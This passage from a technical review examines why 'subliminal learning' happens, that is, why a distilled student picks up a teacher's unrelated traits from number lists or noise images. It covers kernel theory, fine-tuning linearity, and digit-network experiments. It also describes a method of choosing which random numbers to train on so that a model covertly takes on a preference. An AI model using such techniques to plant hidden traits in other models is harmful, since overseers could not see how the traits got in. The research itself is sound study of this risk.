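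The guarantee assumes that the teacher takes a single step on a single digit image. If the teacher takes its step on several digit images at once, the guarantee covers only their total loss, and the student may get worse at some of them. The guarantee still holds when averaging over many noise images, because a sum of positive semi-definite matrices is also positive semi-definite.

To find what limits the size of the effect, split the kernel into its parts. Each output layer affects only its own outputs, so the two sets of outputs can influence each other only through the weights of the body. With $J_b$ as the Jacobian of the body's activations,

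$$M = W_z\,K_b\,W_h^\top, \qquad K_b = J_b(x_o)\,J_b(x_u)^\top,$$

and therefore

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\eta_T\; W_z\, K_b\, \big(W_h^\top W_h\big)\, K_b^\top\, W_z^\top\, e.$$

The rank of the middle matrix, $W_h^\top W_h$, is at most the number of spare outputs. With a single spare output, one noise image can shift the ten digit scores only in one fixed pattern, whatever the teacher learned. Li and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck, which is accurate for a single noise image. The limit is looser for a whole training set, because $K_b$ differs from image to image and each image can contribute a different pattern. This agrees with the projection result, in which the number of rows is the number of outputs times the number of inputs.

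Li and colleagues reasonably argue that the limit disappears for language models, because a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens is far larger than the few thousand activations that feed it. They also treat $W_h^\top W_h$ as roughly a multiple of the identity, which would let every direction through equally. That approximation would hold if the rows of the vocabulary table were random, but in trained models they are not. Madl's experiments rely on rows that point in similar directions, often for words with related meanings.

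The remaining limit comes from $K_b$, which measures how far the training inputs activate the same parts of the body as the inputs on which the trait shows. If $K_b$ is zero, the trait does not transfer. Li and colleagues argue that structured inputs, such as real images, tend to leave this overlap near zero, while random noise activates every part of the body. In their tests on a digit network, training on noise produced more transfer than training on real digits.

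Their explanation doesn't quite fit that result. For the one-hidden-layer network they used, the overlap equals $1 + x_o \cdot x_u$ for every hidden unit that is active on both images, and zero for the others. Two pictures of digits usually share many bright pixels, so their dot product is larger than that of a digit and a noise image of the same overall brightness. A single real image should therefore be a better probe than a single noise image. Noise more likely works better because its images are more varied. Digit images resemble each other, so thousands of them may add few new visible directions, whereas each noise image adds rows unlike the earlier ones.

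### When the network is very wide

Linear theory is exact in the limit of infinite width, but in Jacot and colleagues' theorem, the kernel in that limit has no entries linking one output to another. Training one output therefore changes that output on other inputs but doesn't change the other outputs. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that there is then neither transfer nor forgetting between separate outputs. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for any kernel with independent outputs. In Li and colleagues' network this would mean $M = 0$. The teacher's digit training would not change its spare outputs, so the student would have nothing to copy.

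This happens because the link between a digit score and a spare output is a sum over hidden units of products of random, independent weights, and these products tend to cancel. In a network with a few hundred hidden units, the cancellation is incomplete. The theorems also keep the number of training examples fixed while the number of weights grows without limit, so the rows of $J$ cover a share of all directions that shrinks toward zero. Zhang and Chen's noise experiment instead had 614,400 rows for 102,544 weights, and nearly all directions were visible.

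Fine-tuning also differs because it starts from weights shaped by earlier training. We can still linearize around those weights and use that model's own kernel, whose entry for "7" and "cat" need not be zero. But the approximation assumes a fixed kernel, which means the hidden representations stay close to where they began and the model learns no new features. Halverson objects that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning."

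## Does real fine-tuning stay close to linear?

Halverson's objection is about networks that learn their skills from scratch. A model has much less to learn in fine-tuning. The student in the number-sequence experiment can name animals and continue lists before it sees any of the teacher's data. A small adjustment to a capable model might be nearly linear even if the training that made it capable was not.

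If fine-tuning stays close to linear, a researcher could in principle work out every side effect of distillation from the original model's Jacobian, before any training. The evidence only partly supports linearity. Fine-tuning often looks close to linear by coarse measures, but these can miss the weak links between unrelated outputs that subliminal learning depends on.

### What makes training lazy

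The alternative to the lazy regime is feature learning, in which training substantially changes a network's internal representations and therefore its kernel. Which regime occurs depends largely on how far the weights must move to produce the required change in the outputs.

Suppose a model has two weights that both start at 1, and its score is their product minus 1, multiplied by a fixed scale. The score starts at 0, and training has to raise it to 1. At a scale of 1, both weights must grow to about 1.41, and the score's sensitivity to each weight grows by 41%. At a scale of 100, the weights need to reach only 1.005, and the sensitivities grow by half a percent. Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that rescaling the output can make training lazy without infinite width. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) builds on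 this result.

Width has a similar effect because it spreads the change over many hidden units, but only under some parameterizations. A parameterization is a rule for scaling a network's weights and learning rates as it gets wider. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 units divided by the square root of 10,000. To raise the output by 1, each unit has to rise by only 0.01. If the sum is divided by the number of units instead, each unit has to rise by 1, however wide the network is. Yang and Hu (2021) worked out a parameterization for deep networks, called μP, under which training still changes the features at any width.

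The learning rate also matters, because large steps can move the weights to where the Jacobian is different, while very small steps follow the slope of the loss closely.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, think the two-way division is too simple. They found that in very wide networks the change in each hidden unit vanishes, but the combined size of the changes does not. This matches the arithmetic above, where 10,000 changes of 0.01 have a combined length of 1. A network can therefore be lazy in each unit even though its last hidden layer as a whole moves noticeably.

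### How a moving kernel changes the side effects

With a fixed kernel, the link between "7" and "cat" keeps the same strength and sign throughout training. Longer training brings the student closer to the projection described earlier, but it can't create a link that was absent at the start.

If the kernel changes during training, the link can strengthen, fade or reverse. Suppose a student's score for 7 is the product of its two weights, and its liking for cats is again the first weight alone. The kernel entry that links them then equals the second weight. The weights start at 1 and −0.1, so raising the score for 7 at first lowers the liking for cats, and the student trains until its score for 7 reaches 2. If the Jacobian kept its starting value, as the linear approximation assumes, the liking would fall by about 0.21. But training also raises the second weight, which soon becomes positive,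 and the liking then rises. With small steps, the weights end near 1.60 and 1.25, so the liking for cats increases by about 0.60 overall.

The example is tiny, but products of weights occur wherever one layer feeds another. LoRA adds another product, $BA$. $B$ usually starts at zero, so changing $A$ has no effect at first and begins to matter only as $B$ grows. A LoRA student's kernel must therefore change at least a little, and how much has to be measured by experiment.

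### Tests on language models

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words and has about 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They posed most of the tasks as a blank to fill in. To judge a film review, for instance, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" to complete "It was ...".

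They then replaced the fine-tuned model with a predictor built from the original model's kernel. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the predictor did about as well as fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning by plain gradient descent. But its accuracy at sorting questions by type was only 56.0%, compared with 80.3%.

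A kernel can solve a task that ordinary fine-tuning solves in some other way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the fine-tuned models directly. They tested whether a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the average relative change in the kernel stayed below 2. Eight tasks passed consistently. The researchers say they chose these thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are lenient for the present purpose. A kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass, as would a model whose linear approximation missed nearly half of the improvement.

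The wording of the task made a large difference. The question-sorting prompt was just a colon, which gave little indication of what to fill in. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning becomes linear in very wide models if the pretrained model can already nearly do the task, because its outputs then barely need to change. By this reasoning, the number-sequence experiment should favour linearity, since the student starts as the model that wrote the numbers, minus one instruction. But about half of the animal answers from van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen students were no longer valid, which suggests a substantial change.

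On one of the 14 tasks, sorting news stories by topic, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate was the reason, since very small steps would have been enough for the task but the best-scoring runs used larger ones.

Even if training with Adam is lazy, the one-step theorem's guarantee still does not apply. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for Adam's early steps, in which the training example's gradient is replaced by the signs of its entries. With this kernel, the effect on "cat" of training on "7" no longer equals the effect on "7" of training on "cat". The proof relies on that symmetry to produce a square.

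They also proved that if full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent is linear, LoRA at a high enough rank is linear too and has nearly the same kernel. LoRA would then transfer roughly the same traits as full fine-tuning. But the proof treats LoRA as a random projection of the gradients, and the projection error depends on how long the two gradients are, whether or not they overlap much. At a low rank, this error could outweigh a weak link like the one between numbers and animals.

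Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the gap for LoRA itself, again in RoBERTa-base, at rank 8. They compared each fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its linearized counterpart using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The divergence was 0.54 on film reviews and 0.21 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. A divergence of 0.54 is roughly that between a model that is certain of an answer and one that gives the same answer a probability of 58%.

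A penalty that pulled the weights back toward their starting values narrowed the gap. At one setting, the film-review model's weights moved only about a seventh as far and the model lost almost no accuracy (91.2% instead of 91.6%), but the divergence fell only to 0.43. The paper's title is stronger than these figures justify. They support the conclusion that one can often make fine-tuning more linear without harming the task, and that ordinary LoRA training is not especially linear to begin with.

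Two tests on newer models seem to conflict. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but stays almost parallel to the original, with a cosine above 0.99. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on 256 examples. The kernel barely changed under reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, but it changed far more under supervised fine-tuning, which is how student models usually learn from number lists.

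The two results may be compatible, because relative distance is sensitive to changes in size and cosine is not. If every entry of a kernel doubled, its cosine with the original would be 1, and its relative distance from the original would also be 1. Uniform growth like this doesn't undermine the linear theory, because it speeds up training without changing where the student ends up.

A cosine of 0.99 also leaves room for a change of about 14% of the original kernel's size, at right angles to it. The cosine mostly reflects the largest entries, such as those linking an example to very similar ones, so a small entry linking "7" to "cat" could reverse without visibly affecting it. Madl reports a comparable case in small digit networks, where the linear formula predicted the overlap between the student's first step and the teacher's displacement to within 1%, even though the predicted direction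 of that step matched the real one less well as the teacher moved further.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide networks with transformer decoders, the design behind most chat models, when they start from pretrained weights. The proof doesn't settle whether a given 7-billion-weight model is wide enough. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) nevertheless builds a fine-tuning method on the linear approximation and cites earlier experiments to support it.

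### Do the errors average out over many steps?

Li and colleagues' three-part split of the later updates does not assume a fixed kernel. To write it out for their digit network, follow one digit image $x_o$ and one noise image, and let $T_o$ be the set of teacher steps that trained on $x_o$. At a given point in the student's training, they write the change in the student's digit scores on $x_o$ as

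$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T \Big[\sum_{t \in T_o} M M^\top e_t \;+\; \sum_{t \in T_o} M R_t\, e_t \;+\; \sum_{t \notin T_o} M N_t\, e_t\Big].$$

$M$ is the cross-task kernel at the student's current weights, and $e_t$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores at step $t$. The first sum keeps the form of a square and pushes the student toward the right answer. The second sum is drift, where $R_t$ is the error that arises because the Jacobian was different when the teacher took its step. The third sum is interference from the teacher's training on other images, where $N_t$ links each of those images to the noise image.

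Li and colleagues expect drift and interference to average out, but their own results are hard to square with that.

They score the student on test images, which the teacher never trained on, so $T_o$ is empty for each one. The aligned sum and the drift sum are therefore both zero, and any improvement must come from the interference. Their student classified 75% of the test digits correctly, up from 8% before distillation, so the interference did not average out to zero.

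The likely explanation is that much of the interference is useful. When the teacher trains on one picture of a 3, it gets better at other 3s, and the student inherits some of that improvement. Li and colleagues argue that images of *different* digits contribute little because their Jacobians are nearly at right angles, but they leave out images of the same digit. The same reasoning suggests that a language model fine-tuned only to love owls should pass the trait on more reliably than one that also learned many other things, because all its training examples push in the same direction.

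Harmful interference may not cancel out either. The teacher's weights stay frozen while the student trains, so the teacher's past training steps affect every student update. Fresh noise images vary the size and direction of this effect, but nothing makes it average to zero. If the other things the teacher learned oppose a trait, as in the earlier example with $D = (1, -3)$, they can keep opposing it at every step. Drift can be just as persistent. In the two-weight example above, training moved the link between "7" and "cat" steadily in one direction.

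The formula is also accurate only early in training, because it uses the teacher's distance from the starting point rather than from the student's current weights. Later, the push should shrink as the student's outputs approach the teacher's.

Li and colleagues tracked 1,500 training steps and found that the student's digit scores moved persistently, though noisily, in the helpful direction. That agrees with Kitkana and Arora's measurements, but it measures all three sums together, so it can't show that two of them cancel. Li and colleagues also blame drift and interference for the gap between their best students, at about 83%, and the teacher, at 96%. Noise that averages out would not leave a lasting gap of that size. Part of the gap could instead come from displacement that doesn't show up in the spare outputs.

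### Choosing random numbers by their predicted effect

A more direct check on first-order reasoning needs no teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) use training data made up of 19,990 requests to continue a list, each answered with numbers between 0 and 999 from an ordinary random-number generator.

1. They train a student on all the random numbers for one pass.
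2. They compute the gradient that would make this student more likely to name a chosen animal, say the elephant, in answer to 50 questions, and subtract the average of the same gradient for 16 other animals.
3. They take the inner product of this gradient with the gradient of every number in the training answers. The result is a first-order prediction of whether training on that number pushes the student toward elephants or away from them.
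4. They train a new student from the original model on the same lists, but leave some of the numbers out of the loss. The student still reads those numbers but never has to predict them.

With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, leaving out the 27% of numbers least favourable to elephants raised the share of "elephant" answers from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the 27% most favourable to elephants cut the share to about zero, and leaving out a random 27% changed it little. The share for cats rose from 2% to 54%, and for wolves from 4% to 45%. Animals that the model rarely named were harder to promote. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%, and the share for polar bears barely changed.

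The effect was also graded, as a sum of small contributions should be. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers and left out one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they left out the most favourable tenth to 50% when they left out the most unfavourable. A handful of special numbers could not produce that pattern. In ordinary subliminal learning, the teacher may select numbers in a similar way, by writing some more often than the untouched model would.

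The predictions were much weaker when Long and Paulo computed them on the original model instead of the student already trained on random numbers. Leaving out the opposing numbers then raised the elephant rate to only 25–28%, even when they left out 90% of all the numbers. Leaving out the favourable ones still lowered the rate, to 3% when they left out 27% of all the numbers.

If training were perfectly lazy, the Jacobian would be the same in both models, so the difference could mean that the kernel moved during a single pass. But the difference could also come from changes in the probability the model gives each number, which affects that number's gradient and changes with training even when the Jacobian does not. In either case, a forecast from the starting weights alone missed most of the upward effect.

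Long and Paulo report that the best numbers to leave out differed between models, even those made by the same recipe with a different random seed or order of training data. That fits the idea that the link between a number and an animal arises by chance from a model's particular weights. The method worked best on models that represent a number such as 713 as a single token, but Long and Paulo say they are unsure why it works.

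First-order predictions have done worse on ordinary text. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on various behaviours, removed the top 10% and retrained a LoRA student. For every behaviour except refusing requests, this did no better than removing documents at random. One possible reason is redundancy. If thousands of documents teach the same habit, the remaining 90% can still teach it, whereas the effects of random numbers nearly cancel, so removing those that push in one direction may leave a net effect in the other. *Concept Influence* (FAR.AI, February 2026) found that simple first-order estimates matched or beat a more elaborate standard method with less than a twentieth of the compute, but became less accurate when the data differed greatly from the cases of interest. Lists of numbers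 and questions about animals differ greatly, which makes Long and Paulo's success with them more surprising.

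## What does the wider theory of distillation say is copied?

The linear theory has so far assumed that the teacher and student start from the same weights. In ordinary distillation they usually can't, because the student is a smaller network. For a decade, researchers have studied what such students learn, mostly to explain why distillation makes them more accurate.

Broadly, in the theory of distillation, the student copies part of the teacher's function, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. It can therefore pick up the teacher's habits on inputs it never trained on, provided those habits show in the outputs it imitates. The theory gives much weaker guarantees about any other outputs.

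### Information in the wrong answers

Hinton and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge is better understood as its mapping from inputs to outputs than as its weights. Much of the information about that mapping is in the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. For one handwritten 2, a network might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and for another 2 it might do the reverse. A student could learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s, but they are too small to affect the loss much.

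The remedy was to divide all scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At the temperature of 20 used in the digit test, the first 2 would get a probability of being a 3 about half as large as its probability of being a 2, and the 7 would get about a third. At very high temperatures, the gradient for each score is approximately

$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2},$$

where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the student's and teacher's scores, each centred on zero, and $N$ is the number of classes. The student is then matching raw scores under squared error, including scores that hardly affect the teacher's answers. A trait unrelated to the task could show up in those scores.

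In one experiment, the student saw only pictures of 7s and 8s. It misread 47.3% of all test digits, but the error rate fell to 13.2% after the researchers lowered its built-in tendency to answer 7 or 8. They chose the size of this correction using the test results, so 13.2% is somewhat too low. The student had still learned to read most of the test digits from the teacher's responses to 7s and 8s alone.

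Soft labels can also help without passing on anything specific to the teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) cites later findings that they act partly as regularization, much as slightly blurring the correct labels would. A student's improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it copied the teacher's knowledge. But soft labels can hold more than similarities between classes. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised a fixed set of examples, in some cases with random labels. Students trained on a teacher's soft labels for some of these examples also learned something about the other examples' labels.

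### Copying a function into different weights

Phuong and Lampert prove that a linear student trained on enough inputs recovers its teacher exactly. They assume two classes, a linear teacher, exact soft labels and training to convergence in tiny steps. The result extends to networks with several linear layers if their weights start close to zero.

With fewer inputs than weights, the proof limits how often student and teacher disagree. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a random input lies at an angle of at least $\theta$ to the line along the teacher's weights. With $n$ training inputs, the expected rate of disagreement is at most

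$$p(\beta) + p(90^\circ - \beta)^n$$

for any angle $\beta$ up to 90 degrees. The first term covers inputs on which the teacher is nearly undecided. The second is the chance that all the training inputs are poorly aligned with the teacher's weights. If every input lies within 60 degrees of the line and half lie within 30, ten examples bring the expected disagreement down to about 0.1%.

Phuong and Lampert also proved that an extra training input never widens the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. A single trait can still move away from the teacher's, as in the earlier two-weight example with $D = (1, -3)$, where training on the first score moved the student's liking for cats from 0 to $-1$.

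The earlier work left the extension to nonlinear networks as a hypothesis. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, studied a wide student in the lazy regime, with two classes and one output. They found that the earlier bound on disagreement between student and teacher was useless there. In so many dimensions, nearly every input's gradient is almost perpendicular to the weight change the student needs, so the bound doesn't rule out disagreement on every input. They derived a tighter bound from the angle between the weight change the student needs and the one it makes.

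Their analysis assumes that some change $\Delta_*$ to the student's own weights would reproduce the teacher's outputs on all inputs. Training then takes the student to

$$\Delta_{\text{final}} = P\,\Delta_*,$$

where $P$ projects onto the gradients of the student's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in this formula, so the teacher can have any architecture. If the two models do share a starting point and training is linear, the teacher's displacement $D$ is one possible $\Delta_*$, and the result is the familiar $PD$.

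Developers often train the student on the true labels as well as the teacher's. Ji and Zhu showed that this can correct the teacher's mistakes. At a temperature of 1, if the teacher gives the right answer probability $q$ and the teacher's labels have weight $\rho$ in the loss, the student's target probability for the right answer is $\rho q + (1-\rho)$. When $\rho$ is below one half, a student that fits its targets gets every training example right, however bad the teacher is. But true labels cannot correct a trait that causes no mistakes on the training examples.

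### When the teacher's outputs are hard to fit

A student may have to change its weights a great deal to match even a small change in the teacher's outputs. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, measure this difficulty by

$$Y^\top K^{-1} Y,$$

where $Y$ is the gap between the targets and the student's starting outputs, and $K$ is the student's kernel on the training inputs. In the lazy regime, this "supervision complexity" is the squared length of the weight change the student needs. If the kernel has one direction of strength 100 and another of strength 1, a gap of size 1 costs 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second.

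For kernel classifiers, the student's error is provably at most the sum of the teacher's error, a penalty for matching the teacher's answers by too small a margin, a term that grows with the complexity, and a small statistical allowance. The result applies to neural networks only as far as they behave linearly.

The complexity is limited when the student and teacher start from the same weights. The gap is then $JD$, so the complexity is $|PD|^2$, which can't exceed the squared length of the teacher's own displacement. A student that starts from different weights has no such limit, so a small change for the teacher may be a large one for the student.

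In experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues, a student's accuracy rose with the similarity between its final kernel and the teacher's, but had no clear relation to how often the student matched the teacher's answers on the training images. A student can evidently acquire some of the teacher's kernel during training, though the researchers leave open why. They also found that distillation helps when there is only one wrong answer, so the student can't learn from how the teacher ranks wrong answers. With 100 image categories merged into two, distillation raised a small student's accuracy from 71.5% to 73.6%, and to 76.1% when the student imitated successive snapshots from the teacher's training.

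### Students that fail to match the teacher

In the linear theory, the student eventually matches the teacher on the training data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found that real students often don't. They trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and distilled it into a student of the same design. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes.

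The student could have matched the teacher perfectly, since it would have done so with the teacher's weights, but training found a worse solution. To test how close to those weights the student had to start, the researchers began training at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Starting 25% of the way to the teacher's weights still failed, but starting 37.5% of the way produced nearly 100% agreement.

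Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference. It agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% when it started from unrelated random weights. This is weaker evidence against theories that rely on a shared starting point than it looks, because this teacher had trained from random weights and moved a long way from them. A fine-tuned language model usually stays much closer to the model it came from, so a student that starts from that model probably has the head start it needs. Stanton and colleagues also measured agreement only on the imitated task, not whether a shared start helps to pass on other traits. How hard it is to match the teacher also depends on the task. With enough handwritten characters to train on, a small digit network agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images.

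In the CIFAR-100 experiments, students that matched the teacher more closely were not always more accurate. However, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when students had the same design as their teachers and the datasets were small, closer agreement went with a larger benefit from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%.

### Inherited weaknesses

A student that matches its teacher imperfectly can still inherit particular faults. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared distilled students with students of the same design trained without a teacher. One test used adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes calculated to make a particular network misclassify them. Images that fooled the teacher also fooled the student trained without a teacher 44.2% of the time and the distilled students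 48% to 52% of the time. In a second pair of networks, adversarial images made for an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally. Distillation had passed on this teacher's weaknesses without making the student easier to fool in general.

The effect was larger for colour. A teacher trained to ignore colour changes gave the same answer to a photograph and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. The ordinary student did so 71.3% of the time. A distilled student did so 82.1% of the time, although it was not trained on recoloured images. The gain was considerably smaller when the teacher had no colour training either.

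Students also inherited bias from their teachers. A student trained on a suitably balanced set of faces identified gender about equally well across races. When it also imitated a teacher that did worse on one racial group, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on that group and so became unfair. The students in these experiments also trained on true labels, but this did not prevent the inheritance.

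Ojha and colleagues explain these findings by the linear result, in which enough of the teacher's scores determine its whole decision boundary, including its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. To check this on real networks, they trained a teacher on plain and coloured digits and its students on plain ones only. On coloured digits, the overlap between the student's and teacher's decisions rose from 0.42 without distillation to 0.67 with it. But they averaged only two runs per setting in the main experiments, so the small rise in fooling rates deserves some caution. Traits also passed poorly from transformers to convolutional networks. Adversarial images made for a transformer teacher fooled its distilled students no more often than they fooled the student trained without distillation.

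### Labels that look wrong to people

Research on adversarial images had already shown that a network can learn a real skill from labels that look wrong to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly altered photographs from ten categories until a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen category, then used that category as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data. When all pictures from the same original category received the same wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%.

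They concluded that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the category. Altering the dog photo adds patterns typical of cats, and the new network learns those. As evidence, they found that the first network's adversarial images most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations were unnecessary and described the result as a form of distillation. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network with fresh random weights, trained on these errors alone, reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. He also had a network trained to read digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels read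 91% of real digits correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that the effect they found occurs between networks of different designs, so it can't depend on copying weights. In their view, the new network learns the features that the old one relied on. If the old network associated green backgrounds with frogs, the new one would learn the same association from its mistakes.

Later work narrowed the claim about hidden patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that don't fool other networks and aren't useful for training them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of one 88% accuracy figure to faint traces of sturdier, more ordinary features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) therefore separates adversarial images that exploit predictive patterns from those that exploit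 flaws in one network.

In Wallace's clothing experiment, as with the number lists, the training data appear unrelated to what the student learns. But Wallace's student was tested on the same labels for the ten digits that it had imitated, whereas a student that learns about cats from numbers is tested on answers it never imitated.

### What to expect from a student with different weights

If a trait shows in the imitated outputs, a student with its own weights should acquire some of it, and usually more of it when the training inputs are more varied. The results on colour, bias and clothing fit this prediction. The weak transfer from transformers suggests that the student must also generalise from the training inputs in roughly the way the teacher does.

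If the trait shows only in outputs the student doesn't imitate, imitation may move the student toward the trait or away from it. The earlier student whose score for 7 was its second weight minus its first matched its teacher's score. To copy the teacher's liking for cats as well, it would have had to move by $\Delta_* = (1, 2)$. It actually moved by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the projection of $\Delta_*$ in Ji and Zhu's formula, and came to dislike cats even though this move was partly in the direction of $\Delta_*$.

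The cross-task kernel of Li and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. When teacher and student share their weights, the student's first-order improvement is proportional to the square $|M^\top e|^2$. With separate weights, each model has its own kernel, and the square becomes

$$(M_S^\top e)\cdot(M_T^\top e),$$

where $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher. If the two sets of weights are random and unrelated, this is about as likely to be negative as positive. The student also has to make up the difference between the two models' original outputs, which has nothing to do with the trait and may be much larger than the trait's effect.

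The theories therefore predict that transfer through number lists will be unreliable between different language models, but they don't rule it out. Models trained on similar text could have partly similar kernels, and a wider range of prompts would expose more of the teacher's function. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a result that fits this explanation: transfer across models is possible when the prompts are semantically broad.

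## What happens in small networks where everything can be measured?

Language models are poorly suited to testing which weights a student must share with its teacher, because a single vocabulary layer produces the scores for both "7" and "cat". A small network that classifies handwritten digits can have separate outputs for separate tasks. It also trains quickly enough for researchers to replace its parts one at a time and repeat each test many times. Brockers and colleagues could train a teacher and a student in a few minutes on four processor cores.

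In small networks, a student can learn to read digits by imitating a teacher's outputs that have nothing to do with digits. The student must start with the teacher's digit output layer, but the more outputs it imitates, the less else it has to share with the teacher.

### The digit-classifier experiment

Cloud and colleagues introduced the experiment. As Blank and colleagues recount, their student read more than half of the test digits correctly after imitating three spare outputs. Kitkana and Arora repeated it in these steps:

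1. They build a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare, and give it random starting weights.
2. They train one copy, the teacher, on 50,000 labelled pictures of digits. The training uses only the ten digit outputs.
3. They generate 60,000 images of random noise and run the teacher on them.
4. A second copy, the student, starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs on the noise images.
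5. They test the student's ten digit outputs on 10,000 ordinary pictures of digits.

Training the teacher doesn't change the layer that produces the spare outputs, so those outputs change only because the hidden layers that feed them change. Similarly, training the student leaves its digit output layer at its random starting values, so any skill at reading digits has to come from its hidden layers.

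Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the students read 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%, so a single run is weak evidence about small effects.

### A weak pull that lasts

To measure the weak alignment mentioned earlier, Kitkana and Arora computed two gradients at the student's current weights throughout training. One was the gradient of the imitation loss, which the student was trained to reduce. The other was the gradient of the digit loss on 10,000 labelled pictures that neither model had trained on. If their inner product is positive, a small enough training step on the imitation loss also reduces the digit loss.

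The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Two random directions in this network's space of about 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.002, positive or negative. Because the measured cosines were mostly positive, their effects could add up over the run of about 300 steps, whereas random ones would mostly cancel. The digit loss also fell fastest early in training, when the alignment was strongest.

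To test whether the alignment caused the learning, the researchers removed it by subtracting the part of the imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two agreed. The students' average accuracy dropped to 10.1%, but they imitated the spare outputs as well as before. The subtraction barely slows the imitation because, to first order, it removes a share of the progress equal to the square of the cosine between the gradients, which is about 0.006% at a cosine of 0.0075.

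This is good evidence that the alignment matters, but the test was one-sided. The researchers changed the imitation gradient only on steps where it agreed with the digit gradient, so they removed the components that would lower digit loss and kept those that would raise it. That may be why the students' digit loss rose markedly during training instead of staying level. Removing the digit component on every step would better test whether anything other than this first-order effect contributes.

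A milder intervention had much less effect. Liminal training, which other researchers had proposed for language models, adds a penalty when the student's outputs move away from their original values. Kitkana and Arora kept the penalty at full strength for the first of five passes through the noise images, then reduced it steadily to zero. The students still reached 49.0%. They learned more slowly at first and sped up as the penalty faded. The linear theory suggests this happens because a temporary penalty delays the student but does not change the point it converges to.

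### Which parts have to match?

Li and colleagues used a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 spare outputs. A student that started from the same weights as its teacher classified 75.2% of the test digits correctly, compared with 9.5% for a student that started from different weights.

They also froze parts of the student during training. When they froze both output layers and trained only the hidden layer, the student still reached 73.1%, so changes in the hidden layer account for nearly all of the effect. When they froze the hidden layer, the student scored 8.4%, the same as with no training, because nothing that affects the digit outputs could change.

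Li and colleagues concluded that the student and teacher must share a starting point. Brockers and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by giving the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and they ran each test with 20 seeds. New hidden layers weakened the transfer, but it recovered when the student imitated enough spare outputs. Transfer also survived when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and even when it was a convolutional network.

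The output layers mattered more. A new spare-output layer greatly reduced the transfer, and a new digit output layer eliminated it, no matter how many spare outputs the student imitated. The first two rows of the table are from Li and colleagues, and the rest are from Brockers and colleagues.

| What the student keeps from the teacher's starting weights | How well it reads digits afterwards |
|---|---|
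| Everything | 75.2% correct |
| Nothing | 9.5% correct |
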